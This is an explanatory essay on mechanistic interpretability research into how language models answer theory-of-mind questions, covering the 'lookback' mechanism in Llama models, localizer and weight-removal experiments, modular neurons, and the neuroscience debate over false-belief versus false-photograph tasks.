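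These stories are easier than the Sally-Anne task in two ways. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe, so the model doesn't need to know this already. Also, no character in CausalToM ever has a false belief, because each character fills one container and nobody changes the contents afterwards. The other character either knows what is inside or has no belief about it. CausalToM therefore tests whether a model can track who knows what, but not whether it can track false beliefs.

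Most of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tested still did badly, and only three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who can observe whom. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92.3% with those sentences and 95.2% without them, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.5% and 34.9%.

### What a lookback is

When the model processes the word "coffee", it can't use the question, which comes later and could be about Carla, Bob, the cup or something else. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models therefore learn to store information in a form they can retrieve for many possible questions.

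A cloakroom attendant solves a similar problem with numbered tickets. The attendant pins half of a ticket to a coat, gives the other half to the owner, and later finds the coat by matching the numbers.

In a lookback, the model copies the same reference information to two positions in the text. It stores one copy, the address, alongside the content to be retrieved, called the payload. It places the other copy, the pointer, at the later word where it uses that content. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to that later word.

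The matching happens in the formula that determines how much weight a head gives to each earlier word:

weight ∝ exp(q · k / √d)

Here q is a list of numbers that the head computes from the activation at the later word, k is a list that it computes from the activation at an earlier word, and d is the length of each list. The product q · k is large when the pointer matches the address. For example, if q · k / √d is 6 for "coffee" and 2 for "beer", the head gives "coffee" e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much weight as "beer".

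### Ordering IDs

In the restaurant story, the reference information consists of ordering IDs. An ordering ID is a part of an activation that records whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind to appear in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer have first IDs, and Carla, the cup and the coffee have second IDs. If the story began with Carla filling her cup, the IDs would be swapped.

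Researchers had already found such IDs in texts that don't involve beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) summarises this work using the sentence "The cup is blue and the bowl is green." Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt showed that models attach matching "binding IDs" to an object and its property, so the cup stays paired with blue and the bowl with green. Qin Dai and colleagues then found a small part of the activations that encodes the order of the pairs. By editing it, they could make a model pair an object with a different property.

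CausalToM adds a person to these pairs. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model uses Carla and the cup together to look up what Carla believes about the cup. It doesn't seem to keep a separate record of everything she believes.

### From the question to the answer

By the time the model reaches the question, the activation at the word "coffee" contains an address and a payload. The address consists of the IDs for the second character and the second container, and the payload is the ID for the second drink. The activation at "beer" likewise contains the IDs for the first character, container and drink.

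The question mentions Carla and the cup. The model copies their IDs to the last position in the prompt, the colon after "Answer", where they form a pointer. This pointer matches the address at "coffee", so attention heads bring the ID for the second drink to the colon. Prakash and colleagues call this step the binding lookback.

The colon now has the drink's ID but not its name. In the answer lookback, the ID becomes the pointer and matches the same ID at "coffee". This time the payload is the word itself, and the model answers "coffee".

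The table shows where Prakash and colleagues found each piece of information in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Layers | Position in the text | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 10–23 | the sentences about who can observe whom | a visibility ID |
| 24–31 | those sentences and the words after them | the two copies of the visibility ID, which the model matches |
| 20–34 | the characters and containers | their ordering IDs |
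| 33–38 | the drinks | the address, with the drink's ordering ID beside it |
| 34–52 | the final colon | the ordering ID of the right drink |
| 52–56 | the final colon | the model replaces the ID with the word |

Most of these ranges are the layers where swapping activations between two stories changed the answer as predicted. A swap has no effect if the model hasn't computed the information yet or has already passed it to later words. The ranges can therefore overlap, and they only roughly mark where each step starts and ends.

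### An answer from neither run

The best evidence that the model goes back to "coffee" twice comes from a test in *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, the slides for a conference talk by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues. The slides illustrate the test with two stories. In the first, which is the story above, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. In the second, Carla fills her cup with tea and then Bob fills his bottle with water. The question in both is what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answers are "coffee" and "tea".

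The researchers saved the activation at the final colon of the tea story and put it into the model's run on the coffee story. The model's new answer depends on what that activation contains.

| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the coffee story |
|---|---|
| The word "tea" | tea |
| A reference to Carla or the cup | coffee |
| A reference to the first drink | beer |

When Prakash and colleagues made the swap after layer 56, the model gave the equivalent of "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. But when they made it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently gave the equivalent of "beer".

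"Beer" is not the right answer to either question, and it doesn't appear in the tea story. The copied activation must therefore have contained something like "the first drink", which means tea in one story and beer in the other, rather than the word for a particular drink.

This is much stronger evidence than a patch that only restores a correct answer. It also shows that the activation wasn't just a reference to Carla or her cup, because then the answer would have stayed "coffee".

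### Changing one copy or both

Prakash and colleagues tested the binding lookback by reversing the order of the story's two sentences, so that Carla pours her coffee before Bob pours his beer. This keeps the words the same but changes their ordering IDs. They then copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story onto the same words in the original. When asked what Carla believed was in her cup, the model answered "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. Since each activation was copied onto the same word, the change must have come from the IDs.

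The researchers then swapped the activations at the characters and containers instead. This had little effect unless they kept the activations at the drinks fixed, in which case swapping at layers 20 to 34 also changed the answer to the other drink.

The lookback account predicts both results. When the drinks are held fixed, the swap changes the pointer but not the address, so the pointer matches the wrong drink. When they aren't, the pointer and address change together and still match. An account in which the model simply passes the drink's name forward wouldn't predict this difference.

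In these tests, the model could have given the usual answer by looking up what is in the cup and ignoring Carla. Prakash and colleagues checked this with questions about a container the character knows nothing about, such as what Carla believes is in Bob's bottle. The right answer is "unknown", but when they swapped only the character's ordering ID, the model named a drink. So the model uses the character as well as the container, and this is the closest the mechanism comes to tracking who knows what.

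It is less clear how the model arrives at "unknown". The algorithm Prakash and colleagues wrote out compares the pointer with each address but doesn't specify what happens when none of them matches. An attention head's weights always add up to one, so the head can't retrieve nothing. Something else in the model must turn the failed match into "unknown".

### When one character can see the other

If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model should answer "beer" when asked what Carla believes is in the bottle. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does so with a third step, the visibility lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can observe whom, keeps one copy there as an address, and sends another to the words after it as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the model brings information about Bob to the question and can treat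 Carla as knowing what he did.

To test this, researchers copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other's actions into a story in which she can't. In layers 10 to 23, replacing only the activations for the visibility sentences changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, replacing only those for the question and answer words had the same effect. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both sets did.

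This fits a lookback, because a swap in only one place would leave the pointer and address mismatched. But the same gap could appear if the model passed the information forward gradually between layers 24 and 31, since neither place would then have all of it. Swapping both sets of words would probably work in either case, because together they contain nearly everything that depends on what Carla can see. The evidence for the visibility lookback is therefore weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback, where the swap produced an answer that a simple transfer can't explain.

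Prakash and colleagues think the visibility lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the character being watched, in this case Bob, but this is also uncertain. When they stopped the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the model did worse even in layers where both characters' IDs should already have been available. This suggests that the model also needs other information from the earlier sentences, but it is unclear what that information is.

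With only two characters, we can't tell whether the payload is Bob's ID, a reference to "the other person", or just a signal that Carla knows everything. Adding a third person whom Carla can't see would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Other models and real false beliefs

Prakash and colleagues repeated the swaps in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is nearly six times as large, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found the same steps in both. These were the only other models to score above 80% on both versions of CausalToM, so the results show that models which do well on the task solve it in similar ways, but not why other models fail. The experiments also used only stories that each model answered correctly, so they don't explain the mistakes these models make.

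The test on BigToM matters more for theory of mind because some of its characters have false beliefs. In one example, the right answer to a story about milk was the second of its two options, "almond milk", and the right answer to an unrelated story was the first of its two options, "thrilling plot". The researchers took the activation at the final position of the unrelated story and put it into the model's run on the milk story. When they did this at layers between 33 and 51, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered "oat milk", the first option in the milk story. As in the restaurant test, the new answer wasn't the right answer to either story, and the change happened at almost the same layers.

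To test the visibility lookback in BigToM, Prakash and colleagues swapped activations between true-belief and false-belief versions of the stories. Swapping the activations for the sentence about what the character saw changed the answer up to layer 17, and swapping only those for the question changed it after layer 26. The pattern was similar to the one in CausalToM, but it leaves the same alternative open. They call the BigToM results preliminary because the stories didn't allow all the swaps they had made in CausalToM.

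Another research group has since found related evidence in stories with mistaken characters. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied 26 attention heads in layers 42 to 46 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These heads attended mainly to an object's old location when a character had missed its move, and mainly to the new location when she had seen it. The researchers could switch the heads' attention from one location to the other by adding or removing a single direction in the activations just before these layers.

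The signal therefore affects where the heads attend, as a pointer would. But Sahin and colleagues warn that with only two locations, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a simple bias towards one of them.

### Beliefs from sight and stated beliefs

In CausalToM, the model must infer what characters know from what they did or saw, but a text can also state a belief outright. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele and colleagues compared the two cases. In one text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Models with about seven billion parameters correctly continued "Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue". When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases.

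When the text instead said directly that a character believed the cup was blue, adding a sentence about what she could see made almost no difference. Yet the model stored stated beliefs and beliefs inferred from sight in much the same way. For each kind, a small part of the activations controlled the model's answer, and that same part also largely controlled its answer about the other kind.

Steele and colleagues interpret the lookback as the step that works out Carol's belief from what she saw and puts the result where a stated belief would go. That would explain how the two findings fit together. But the researchers showed the effect of sight only by changing the text and haven't located that step in the model, so their study doesn't confirm the visibility lookback.

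### Longer stories

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the numbering system works for more than two people, using stories with three people, three containers and three drinks. All three models could answer when nobody saw anyone else's actions, and swaps in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same binding and answer lookbacks. This makes it less likely that the "pointer" is only a bias towards one of two drinks. But none of the models could reliably answer when the three-person stories said who could see whom, so the researchers couldn't test the visibility lookback there.

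Models need more than ordering IDs to retrieve facts from much longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve facts from lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." Geiger also worked on the lookback study.

They distinguished three ways a model could find what someone loves. For a question about Ann, it could look for the first pair in the list, the pair that contains "Ann", or the word "ale" itself. To tell these apart, they saved an activation from a question about Ann on another list, where she came second and loved pie. They then put it into a run on the list above, where the question was about Tim. The model should output "jam" if the activation refers to the second pair, "ale" if it refers to Ann, and "pie" if it refers to the word itself.

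In lists of 20 groups, position alone determined the answer only near the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the other two methods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple formula that combines all three methods. Its predictions for one model scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities are identical to the model's. A formula based only on exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 scored by treating every answer as equally likely.

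Bob and Carla's story has only two people, so each is always first or last, where tracking people by position works best. The ordering IDs that explain so much of how LLaMA handles CausalToM therefore probably explain less of how a model follows a novel or a long meeting.

Answering questions about nested beliefs may also take more than passing IDs along. The IDs of Carla and the cup move from the question to the final position, much like the information about each person in the nested questions that You and colleagues studied. Those two IDs are enough to identify the drink, but answering a nested question about Amy, Ben and Carol also requires working out what each of them thinks about the others. CausalToM has no nested questions.

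### What "localised" means here

Prakash and colleagues know roughly at which layers and words Llama-3-70B-Instruct holds each piece of information, and which part of the activation contains it. They have no list of components like the one Wang and colleagues made for GPT-2 small, which covers the 26 attention heads that pick the right name in a sentence. Saying that a skill has been "localised" can therefore suggest a more compact module than researchers have found.

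They found that part by collecting 500 activations for each experiment and working out the main directions in which they vary. They then trained a filter to select as few of these directions as possible while still producing the predicted answer. A set of directions like this is called a low-rank subspace. The researchers could then swap just the part of the activation in the subspace and leave the rest alone:

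new activation = P × (activation from the other story) + (I − P) × (original activation)

Here P is a matrix that keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's activations have 8,192 dimensions at each word, so a subspace built from 500 examples can cover at most about 6% of them. In the test at the final colon, swapping only the part inside the subspace had the same effect as swapping the whole activation.

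A trained filter can find directions that change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* cites a more extreme version of this problem, in which a flexible enough way of matching activations to an algorithm can make any network appear to follow any algorithm. This is a smaller concern for the lookbacks, because the filter can only choose among fixed directions, and because swapping whole activations, which needs no training, gave the same results.

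The subspaces also depend on the kind of text. Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses a pointer to find the answer in both CausalToM and BigToM, but the pointer lies in substantially different directions in the two datasets.

Some researchers look for individual components. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for discovering how models work, ranks attention heads by their importance to questions about beliefs and reports "belief heads" in two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Prakash and colleagues looked for the heads involved in the answer lookback by checking which heads' weights align with the subspaces. The best matches were in the later layers, as expected, but Prakash and colleagues didn't remove those heads to see whether the model could still answer.

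The traced steps run from about layer 10 to layer 56, which is more than half of the model's layers. Those layers also process everything else the model reads.

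## Does removing a few units or weights remove the skill?

Prakash and colleagues didn't remove the attention heads they identified in LLaMA, but other researchers have run removal experiments, mostly on other models and with other methods of choosing what to remove. No model in these experiments lost only the ability to follow characters' beliefs.

A lower score after removing a part shows only that the model needed that part for something in the task. If the part is specific to reasoning about minds, removing it should do much less harm to tasks that don't need that reasoning but do need the same other skills, such as finding words from earlier in a story and choosing between two places.

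### A method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists use a procedure called a functional localizer to find the brain regions involved in thinking about minds. They record brain activity while people read two sets of stories that are as alike as possible, except that only one set requires thinking about someone's mind. They then study the regions that respond more to that set.

Researchers usually compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated pictures or records. In one belief story, the Garcia family goes home when rain stops a game at 3-3, and they don't know that play later resumed and the game ended 5-3. In one control story, novels from the early 1900s describe a country as rich, although a plague has since ruined its economy.

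AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted this method to language models. They gave a model both sets of stories and recorded the activation of every unit, meaning each number in each layer's output. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 units. For each unit they calculated a t-statistic, which compares the difference between the two sets with the variation within them:

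t = (mean on belief stories − mean on control stories) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation within each set, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stories. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.5 on control stories, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. With 10 stories of each kind, t is 2.2. With 100 of each, it is 7.1, so the same difference is much easier to tell from chance.

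AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the 1% of units with the highest t values to zero and retested the model. Zeroing any 1% of units may damage a model somewhat, so they also zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units for comparison.

### Ten stories of each kind

The method works well for language itself. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the units that responded most to sentences compared with strings of made-up words, GPT-2 XL's average on three language tests fell from 71.0% to 58.0%. Removing random units lowered it only to 68.8%. The researchers used GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Large only in the language experiments, and tested theory of mind in ten newer models that could follow instructions.

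They located the belief units with ten belief stories and ten photograph stories, then tested the models on Sally-Anne-style questions from ToMi. The table gives the percentage of false-belief questions that four of the ten models answered correctly, and the average for all ten models.

| Model | Intact | Belief units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |
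| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Average of all ten | 61.7 | 50.9 | 53.8 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues found signs of specialised belief units in four of the ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But removing random units lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's score as much as removing belief units did, and lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score far more. On true-belief questions, removing random units did slightly more harm on average than removing belief units. When true-belief and false-belief questions count equally, the models averaged about 60% after either removal, down from 65%.

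Phi-3.5-Mini's results also show that a lower score on false-belief questions doesn't necessarily mean a model has lost the skill. After either removal, the answer it gives most often changed. It named the object's current location almost every time, and its score on true-belief questions rose from 86% to at least 97%.

The small number of stories may explain the mixed results. Selecting the top 1% of units always returns some units, even if none of them has anything to do with beliefs. With ten stories of each kind, about 1% of units would reach a t of 2.6 by chance. Some of the units may therefore have been selected by chance, and others may have responded to something else that differs between the sets, such as words about people.

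Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment on eleven language models and three tests of false belief, using the same number of stories. Removing the belief units did not lower scores significantly more than removing random units or the units with the lowest activation. They also located units that respond more to hard arithmetic problems than to easy ones. On all three tests, removing these arithmetic units lowered scores more than removing the belief units did.

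This is strong evidence that the localizer, with so few stories, doesn't find the units that matter most for belief questions. It doesn't mean that models use arithmetic to work out what Sally thinks, since units that respond to hard sums may do something that many difficult tasks require.

### A larger set of stories

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 1,400 stories instead of 20. GPT-5 wrote them, following examples from brain-imaging research. The stories cover false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral decisions.

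Some of the controls closely match the belief versions. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The belief version asks what Ben thinks Nora is doing, and the control asks how much money he will have. Because both use the same story, a difference in activations can't come from the story's wording, though it could come from the question's.

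Tsvilodub and colleagues built eight localizers from these stories and applied them to 20 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. They tested whether the same units support theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as in irony. For each localizer, they compared removing the selected units with removing the same number of units whose activations differed least between the two kinds of story.

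| | Fall compared with the intact model | Extra fall compared with the control removal |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

The brackets hold 95% intervals. The figures come from a type of regression that normally works in log-odds, so 0.06 doesn't mean 6 percentage points. If a model starts at 70% on theory-of-mind questions, removing the selected units (a fall of 0.25) would take it to about 64.5%, and the control removal would take it to about 65.9%. The difference is a little over one percentage point, with an interval from about half a point to two and a half.

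The interval excludes zero, so the selected units probably matter slightly more than the control units. But removing units chosen for showing no preference for belief stories causes a fall about three-quarters as large, so most of the damage isn't evidence that the selected units have a special role in reasoning about minds.

Removing the control units may do so much harm because of how Tsvilodub and colleagues chose them. They call these units the "least active", but they chose units whose activation barely differs between the two kinds of story, which can include units that are highly active on every story. Setting such a unit to zero could disrupt anything the model does. A weaker control removal might have produced a larger margin, but it would have been a less demanding test.

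Even the small margin may not reflect reasoning about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested some of the models on entity tracking, which means following what is in each box as objects are moved around in a text. Removing the selected units had a similar effect on entity tracking and a less consistent effect on analogy problems. Most false-belief questions require a model to track objects, so the selected units could be helping only with that part of the task.

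The models' scores on two tests of general language didn't clearly fall. However, the interval for that change runs from a slight improvement to a fall of 0.35, so the loss could be as large as the one on theory of mind. The localizers based on false beliefs and economic games produced the extra harm, but the one based on communication, which should be closest to pragmatics, didn't.

### Changing a tiny share of the weights

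The experiments above remove activations, while Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed a model's weights in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* under another title. They report that changing as little as 0.001% of the weights substantially lowers a model's score on both false-belief tasks and the matching control tasks.

To choose the weights, they gave the model belief stories and measured its loss, which is higher the less probable it finds the correct next word. They then calculated how much a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, and averaged the squares:

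sensitivity = average over stories of (∂loss/∂weight)²

Squaring keeps positive and negative effects from canceling out. If increasing a weight raises the loss on one story at a rate of 2 and lowers it on another at the same rate, the average effect is zero but the sensitivity is 4. Near the end of training, the sensitivity roughly indicates how fast the loss would rise if the weight moved away from its learned value.

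Many weights that matter for belief stories also matter for any text. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked the weights again using ordinary web pages, and selected only those that ranked near the top for belief stories but not for web pages. They replaced each selected weight with the average of the unselected weights in the same matrix.

The exclusion covers only the weights that ranked highest for ordinary text. For Llama-3-8B, each list held the top 0.003% of the weights in each matrix, so a weight that ranked just below that cutoff for ordinary text could still count as a "theory-of-mind" weight.

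Wu and colleagues tested the models on Kosinski's tasks and scored each type of story separately. The table shows the results for two similar models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| | Llama-3-8B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
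|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, unexpected contents | 66.0% | 32.0% | 68.5% | 67.0% |
| False belief, moved object | 48.0% | 20.0% | 46.0% | 39.0% |
| Average of the six true-belief controls | 63.3% | 56.7% | 61.7% | 50.3% |
| Average of all eight | 61.7% | 49.0% | 60.6% | 50.9% |
| Perplexity | 6.14 | 7.46 | 6.25 | 6.44 |

A general loss of ability could explain much of the fall in Llama-3-8B's false-belief scores. Its perplexity rose by more than a fifth, and the changed model did about as well as an intact Llama-3.2-3B, which is less than half its size, averaged 50.6% on the stories and had a perplexity of 7.82. The effect still looks specific to false beliefs in one respect, because those scores fell by about half while the controls fell much less.

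Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity hardly changed, so general damage is a less likely explanation for its lower scores. However, its scores fell mostly on the true-belief controls, where characters know the truth. It still answered nearly as many false-belief questions about unexpected contents correctly as before.

The pattern is even less consistent in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing these weights raised the false-belief score on unexpected-contents stories from 18.5% to 54.5%, while some control scores fell sharply and the overall average stayed at about 38%. The change evidently affects how models answer such stories, but it often seems to shift them towards one answer or the other.

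### The link to word order

Wu and colleagues trace the effect to rotary position encoding, a method that many models use to keep track of word order. The two lists of numbers that an attention head compares are called the query, at the current word, and the key, at an earlier word. Rotary encoding treats each list as a series of pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that depends on the word's position:

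angle = position × b^(−2m/d)

Here m is the number of the pair, counting from zero, d is the length of the list, and b is a large constant, such as 50,000. The first pair turns by about 57 degrees per token, while the last takes more than 200,000 tokens to complete a full turn. When the head compares two words, the difference between their rotations depends only on how far apart the words are, so the head can take distance into account.

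In models with this encoding, the largest activations tend to occur in a few of the slower pairs. Many of the sensitive weights in the query and key matrices belong to those pairs, so changing these weights disrupts the comparisons that attention depends on.

Many attention heads normally give much of their attention to the first token, which absorbs attention that isn't needed elsewhere. At positions where this pattern shifted, the angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees after the change, so the two matched less well and some of the attention went to other words. In one example from Llama-3-8B, a head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began to attend to commas.

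This plausibly explains how such a small change could do so much damage. But it describes a problem with attention in general, which models need for every task that requires finding something earlier in a text.

### Does social reasoning sit in those weights?

Press coverage of the study made a much stronger claim than the study itself. Petrova (2025), in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, wrote that the ability comes from "an exceptionally small and specialized subset" of a model's parameters. *Mind Readers* (2025), a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the researchers' five universities, also described a small, specialised set of connections that handle social reasoning.

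The experiments support the word "small" but not "specialized". The same change made most of the models worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and lowered most of their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Petrova's article reports that the damage went beyond social reasoning, but its headline doesn't reflect this.

Wu and colleagues point out that the MMLU scores fell most in subjects such as business ethics, which they consider closer to theory of mind. But scores on logical fallacies also fell sharply, and spotting a fallacy doesn't usually require working out what anyone believes.

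They interpret the copying failures as evidence that the models had trouble locating words in the text, but their score doesn't measure this directly. It counts how many of the original tokens appear anywhere in the reply, so a model that repeated every word in the wrong order would get full marks.

The choice of which results to report also makes the effect look larger. For each model, the paper tried changing between 0.0002% and 0.005% of the weights and reported the setting that lowered the theory-of-mind score most. Some of that drop is probably luck, but selection can't explain all of it, because changing the same number of random weights made virtually no difference at any setting.

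Random weights are a weak comparison, however, because most of a model's billions of weights have little influence and a random sample will contain few important ones. A better comparison would use weights chosen in the same way for their sensitivity to another task, such as answering questions about where objects are. If changing those weights lowered the belief scores just as much, there would be no reason to call the original set "theory-of-mind" weights.

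The results for Jamba-1.5-Mini also count against the claim that removing a few weights removes the skill. This model combines attention with a different kind of layer and doesn't use rotary encoding. Before any change, it averaged 61.8% on the belief stories, almost the same as Llama-3-8B. Wu and colleagues found no setting that lowered its score, and the average rose to 63.4% at the one they reported. A model can therefore do as well as Llama-3-8B on these stories without depending on such a small set of weights.

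Petrova presents the contrast with Jamba as confirmation that social reasoning is tied to rotary encoding in the models that use it. The contrast fits that explanation, but Jamba is only one model and differs from the others in more than its position encoding. Comparing two models that are identical except for the encoding would be a much better test.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

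The best evidence that models have parts specialised for social reasoning comes from a different selection method. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied neurons, here meaning single numbers inside the feed-forward parts of a model, using 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

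Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. In a social example, someone either takes credit for another person's work or helps with a flat tyre, which changes the expected emotion from anger to gratitude. Han and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributes to the change in the answer:

estimated effect = change in activation × effect of a small change in activation on the logit difference

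For example, if a neuron's activation rises by 3 and each unit of increase lowers the logit difference by 0.1, the estimated effect is −0.3. A localizer would select any neuron whose activation differs consistently between two sets of stories, even if that difference doesn't affect the answer. This method would give that neuron a score of zero.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activations with those from the altered input while the model worked on a different task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

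| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same area | Tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Neurons selected using one social task mattered about four times as much for other social tasks as for tasks in other areas. This separation is much clearer than with the localizers, possibly because Han and colleagues selected neurons by their influence on the answer. They also used larger models than AlKhamissi and colleagues did, which may have contributed. The choice of replacement values probably didn't contribute, because setting the activations to zero gave similar results.

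Shared vocabulary could produce a similar pattern, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues checked this partly by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not social reasoning from physical or formal reasoning. The separation between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to depend on being able to do the tasks.

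Removing the social neurons still had less effect on their own area than removing the other groups had on theirs. An average fall of 7.9 points leaves most of a model's social reasoning intact, although the fall may be larger on the task used to find the neurons, which these averages exclude. "Social reasoning" also covers more than beliefs, as the example about anger and gratitude shows. Grammar, sums and questions about floating objects differ from a false-belief story in many ways besides not involving a mind, so they are a less demanding comparison than a story about an outdated photograph.

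## Is the mechanism specific to minds?

The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear, responds more when people read stories about false beliefs than when they read stories about outdated photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that the region specialises in thinking about minds, but others disagree. Sahin and colleagues made a similar comparison inside a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found that largely the same attention heads handle both kinds of story, and that these heads also handle questions about computer code.

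### The photograph task

Debbie Zaitchik introduced the photograph task in her doctoral thesis, *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989). In one of her puppet shows, Bert photographs Rubber Duckie on a bed, and then Ernie puts her back in the bathtub. The child sees only the back of the photograph and has to say where Rubber Duckie is in the picture (on the bed).

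This has the same structure as the Sally-Anne task. Both require the child to remember two places, keep the events in order and hold back the answer that is true now. Only the Sally-Anne story involves a belief, so a part of a brain or a model that matters equally for both stories is probably handling one or more of these shared demands.

Children found the photographs at least as hard as the beliefs. In one experiment, four-year-olds were right 94% of the time about beliefs and 72% of the time about photographs. Zaitchik also built a tube in which one toy dropped into a hidden compartment while a second stayed at the top. Three-year-olds were right 25% of the time about the photographs and 70% of the time about where the toys were, so keeping track of two objects wasn't their main problem. She concluded that young children have trouble with representations in general, both beliefs and pictures.

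The photograph task has weaknesses as a control. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, confirmed that it is as hard as the false-belief task on average, but found no substantial correlation between children's scores on the two, which suggests they draw on different abilities. Perner also objected that an old photograph correctly shows how things were, whereas Sally is wrong about how things are now. Someone could answer the photograph question just by remembering the earlier scene.

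### The dispute over the brain region

In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They first located areas near the temporoparietal junction, on both sides of the brain, that responded more to stories about beliefs than to stories about hidden physical causes, such as water boiling away. In seven people who also read stories about photographs, the signal in these areas rose by 1.6% for false-belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories. In a larger group, the areas responded no more to descriptions of someone's appearance than to descriptions of objects, so they weren't just responding to people.

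Brain activity differs reliably between belief and photograph stories, though it is less certain what the difference means. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* found the difference in 462 adults without autism, and in many of the same regions in autistic adults.

The photograph stories may be harder than the belief stories. Saxe and Kanwisher found that participants took longer to answer questions about photographs, and saw this as evidence that the extra response to beliefs wasn't due to difficulty. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, argued that it could be. Their 15 participants made the most mistakes on questions about what a photograph showed, and those with better working memory made fewer. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction falls as people hold more in mind, so the photograph stories may have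 lowered it. But Callejas and colleagues didn't scan anyone, so they couldn't test this explanation directly.

Another possibility is that the region helps redirect attention. In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* (2008), Mitchell had 20 people press a key to show which side of a screen a star appeared on. An arrow beforehand usually pointed to the correct side. The area that responded more strongly to stories about beliefs also responded more strongly when the arrow had pointed to the wrong side, although this task involves no beliefs except perhaps the participant's own.

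*Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009) repeated the comparison with measurements about 14 times finer by volume. Only 2% of the active volume responded to both tasks, and the two peaks were 6 to 10 millimetres apart. Mitchell's scans could barely have separated areas that close together. This answers his objection well but leaves the working memory objection open.

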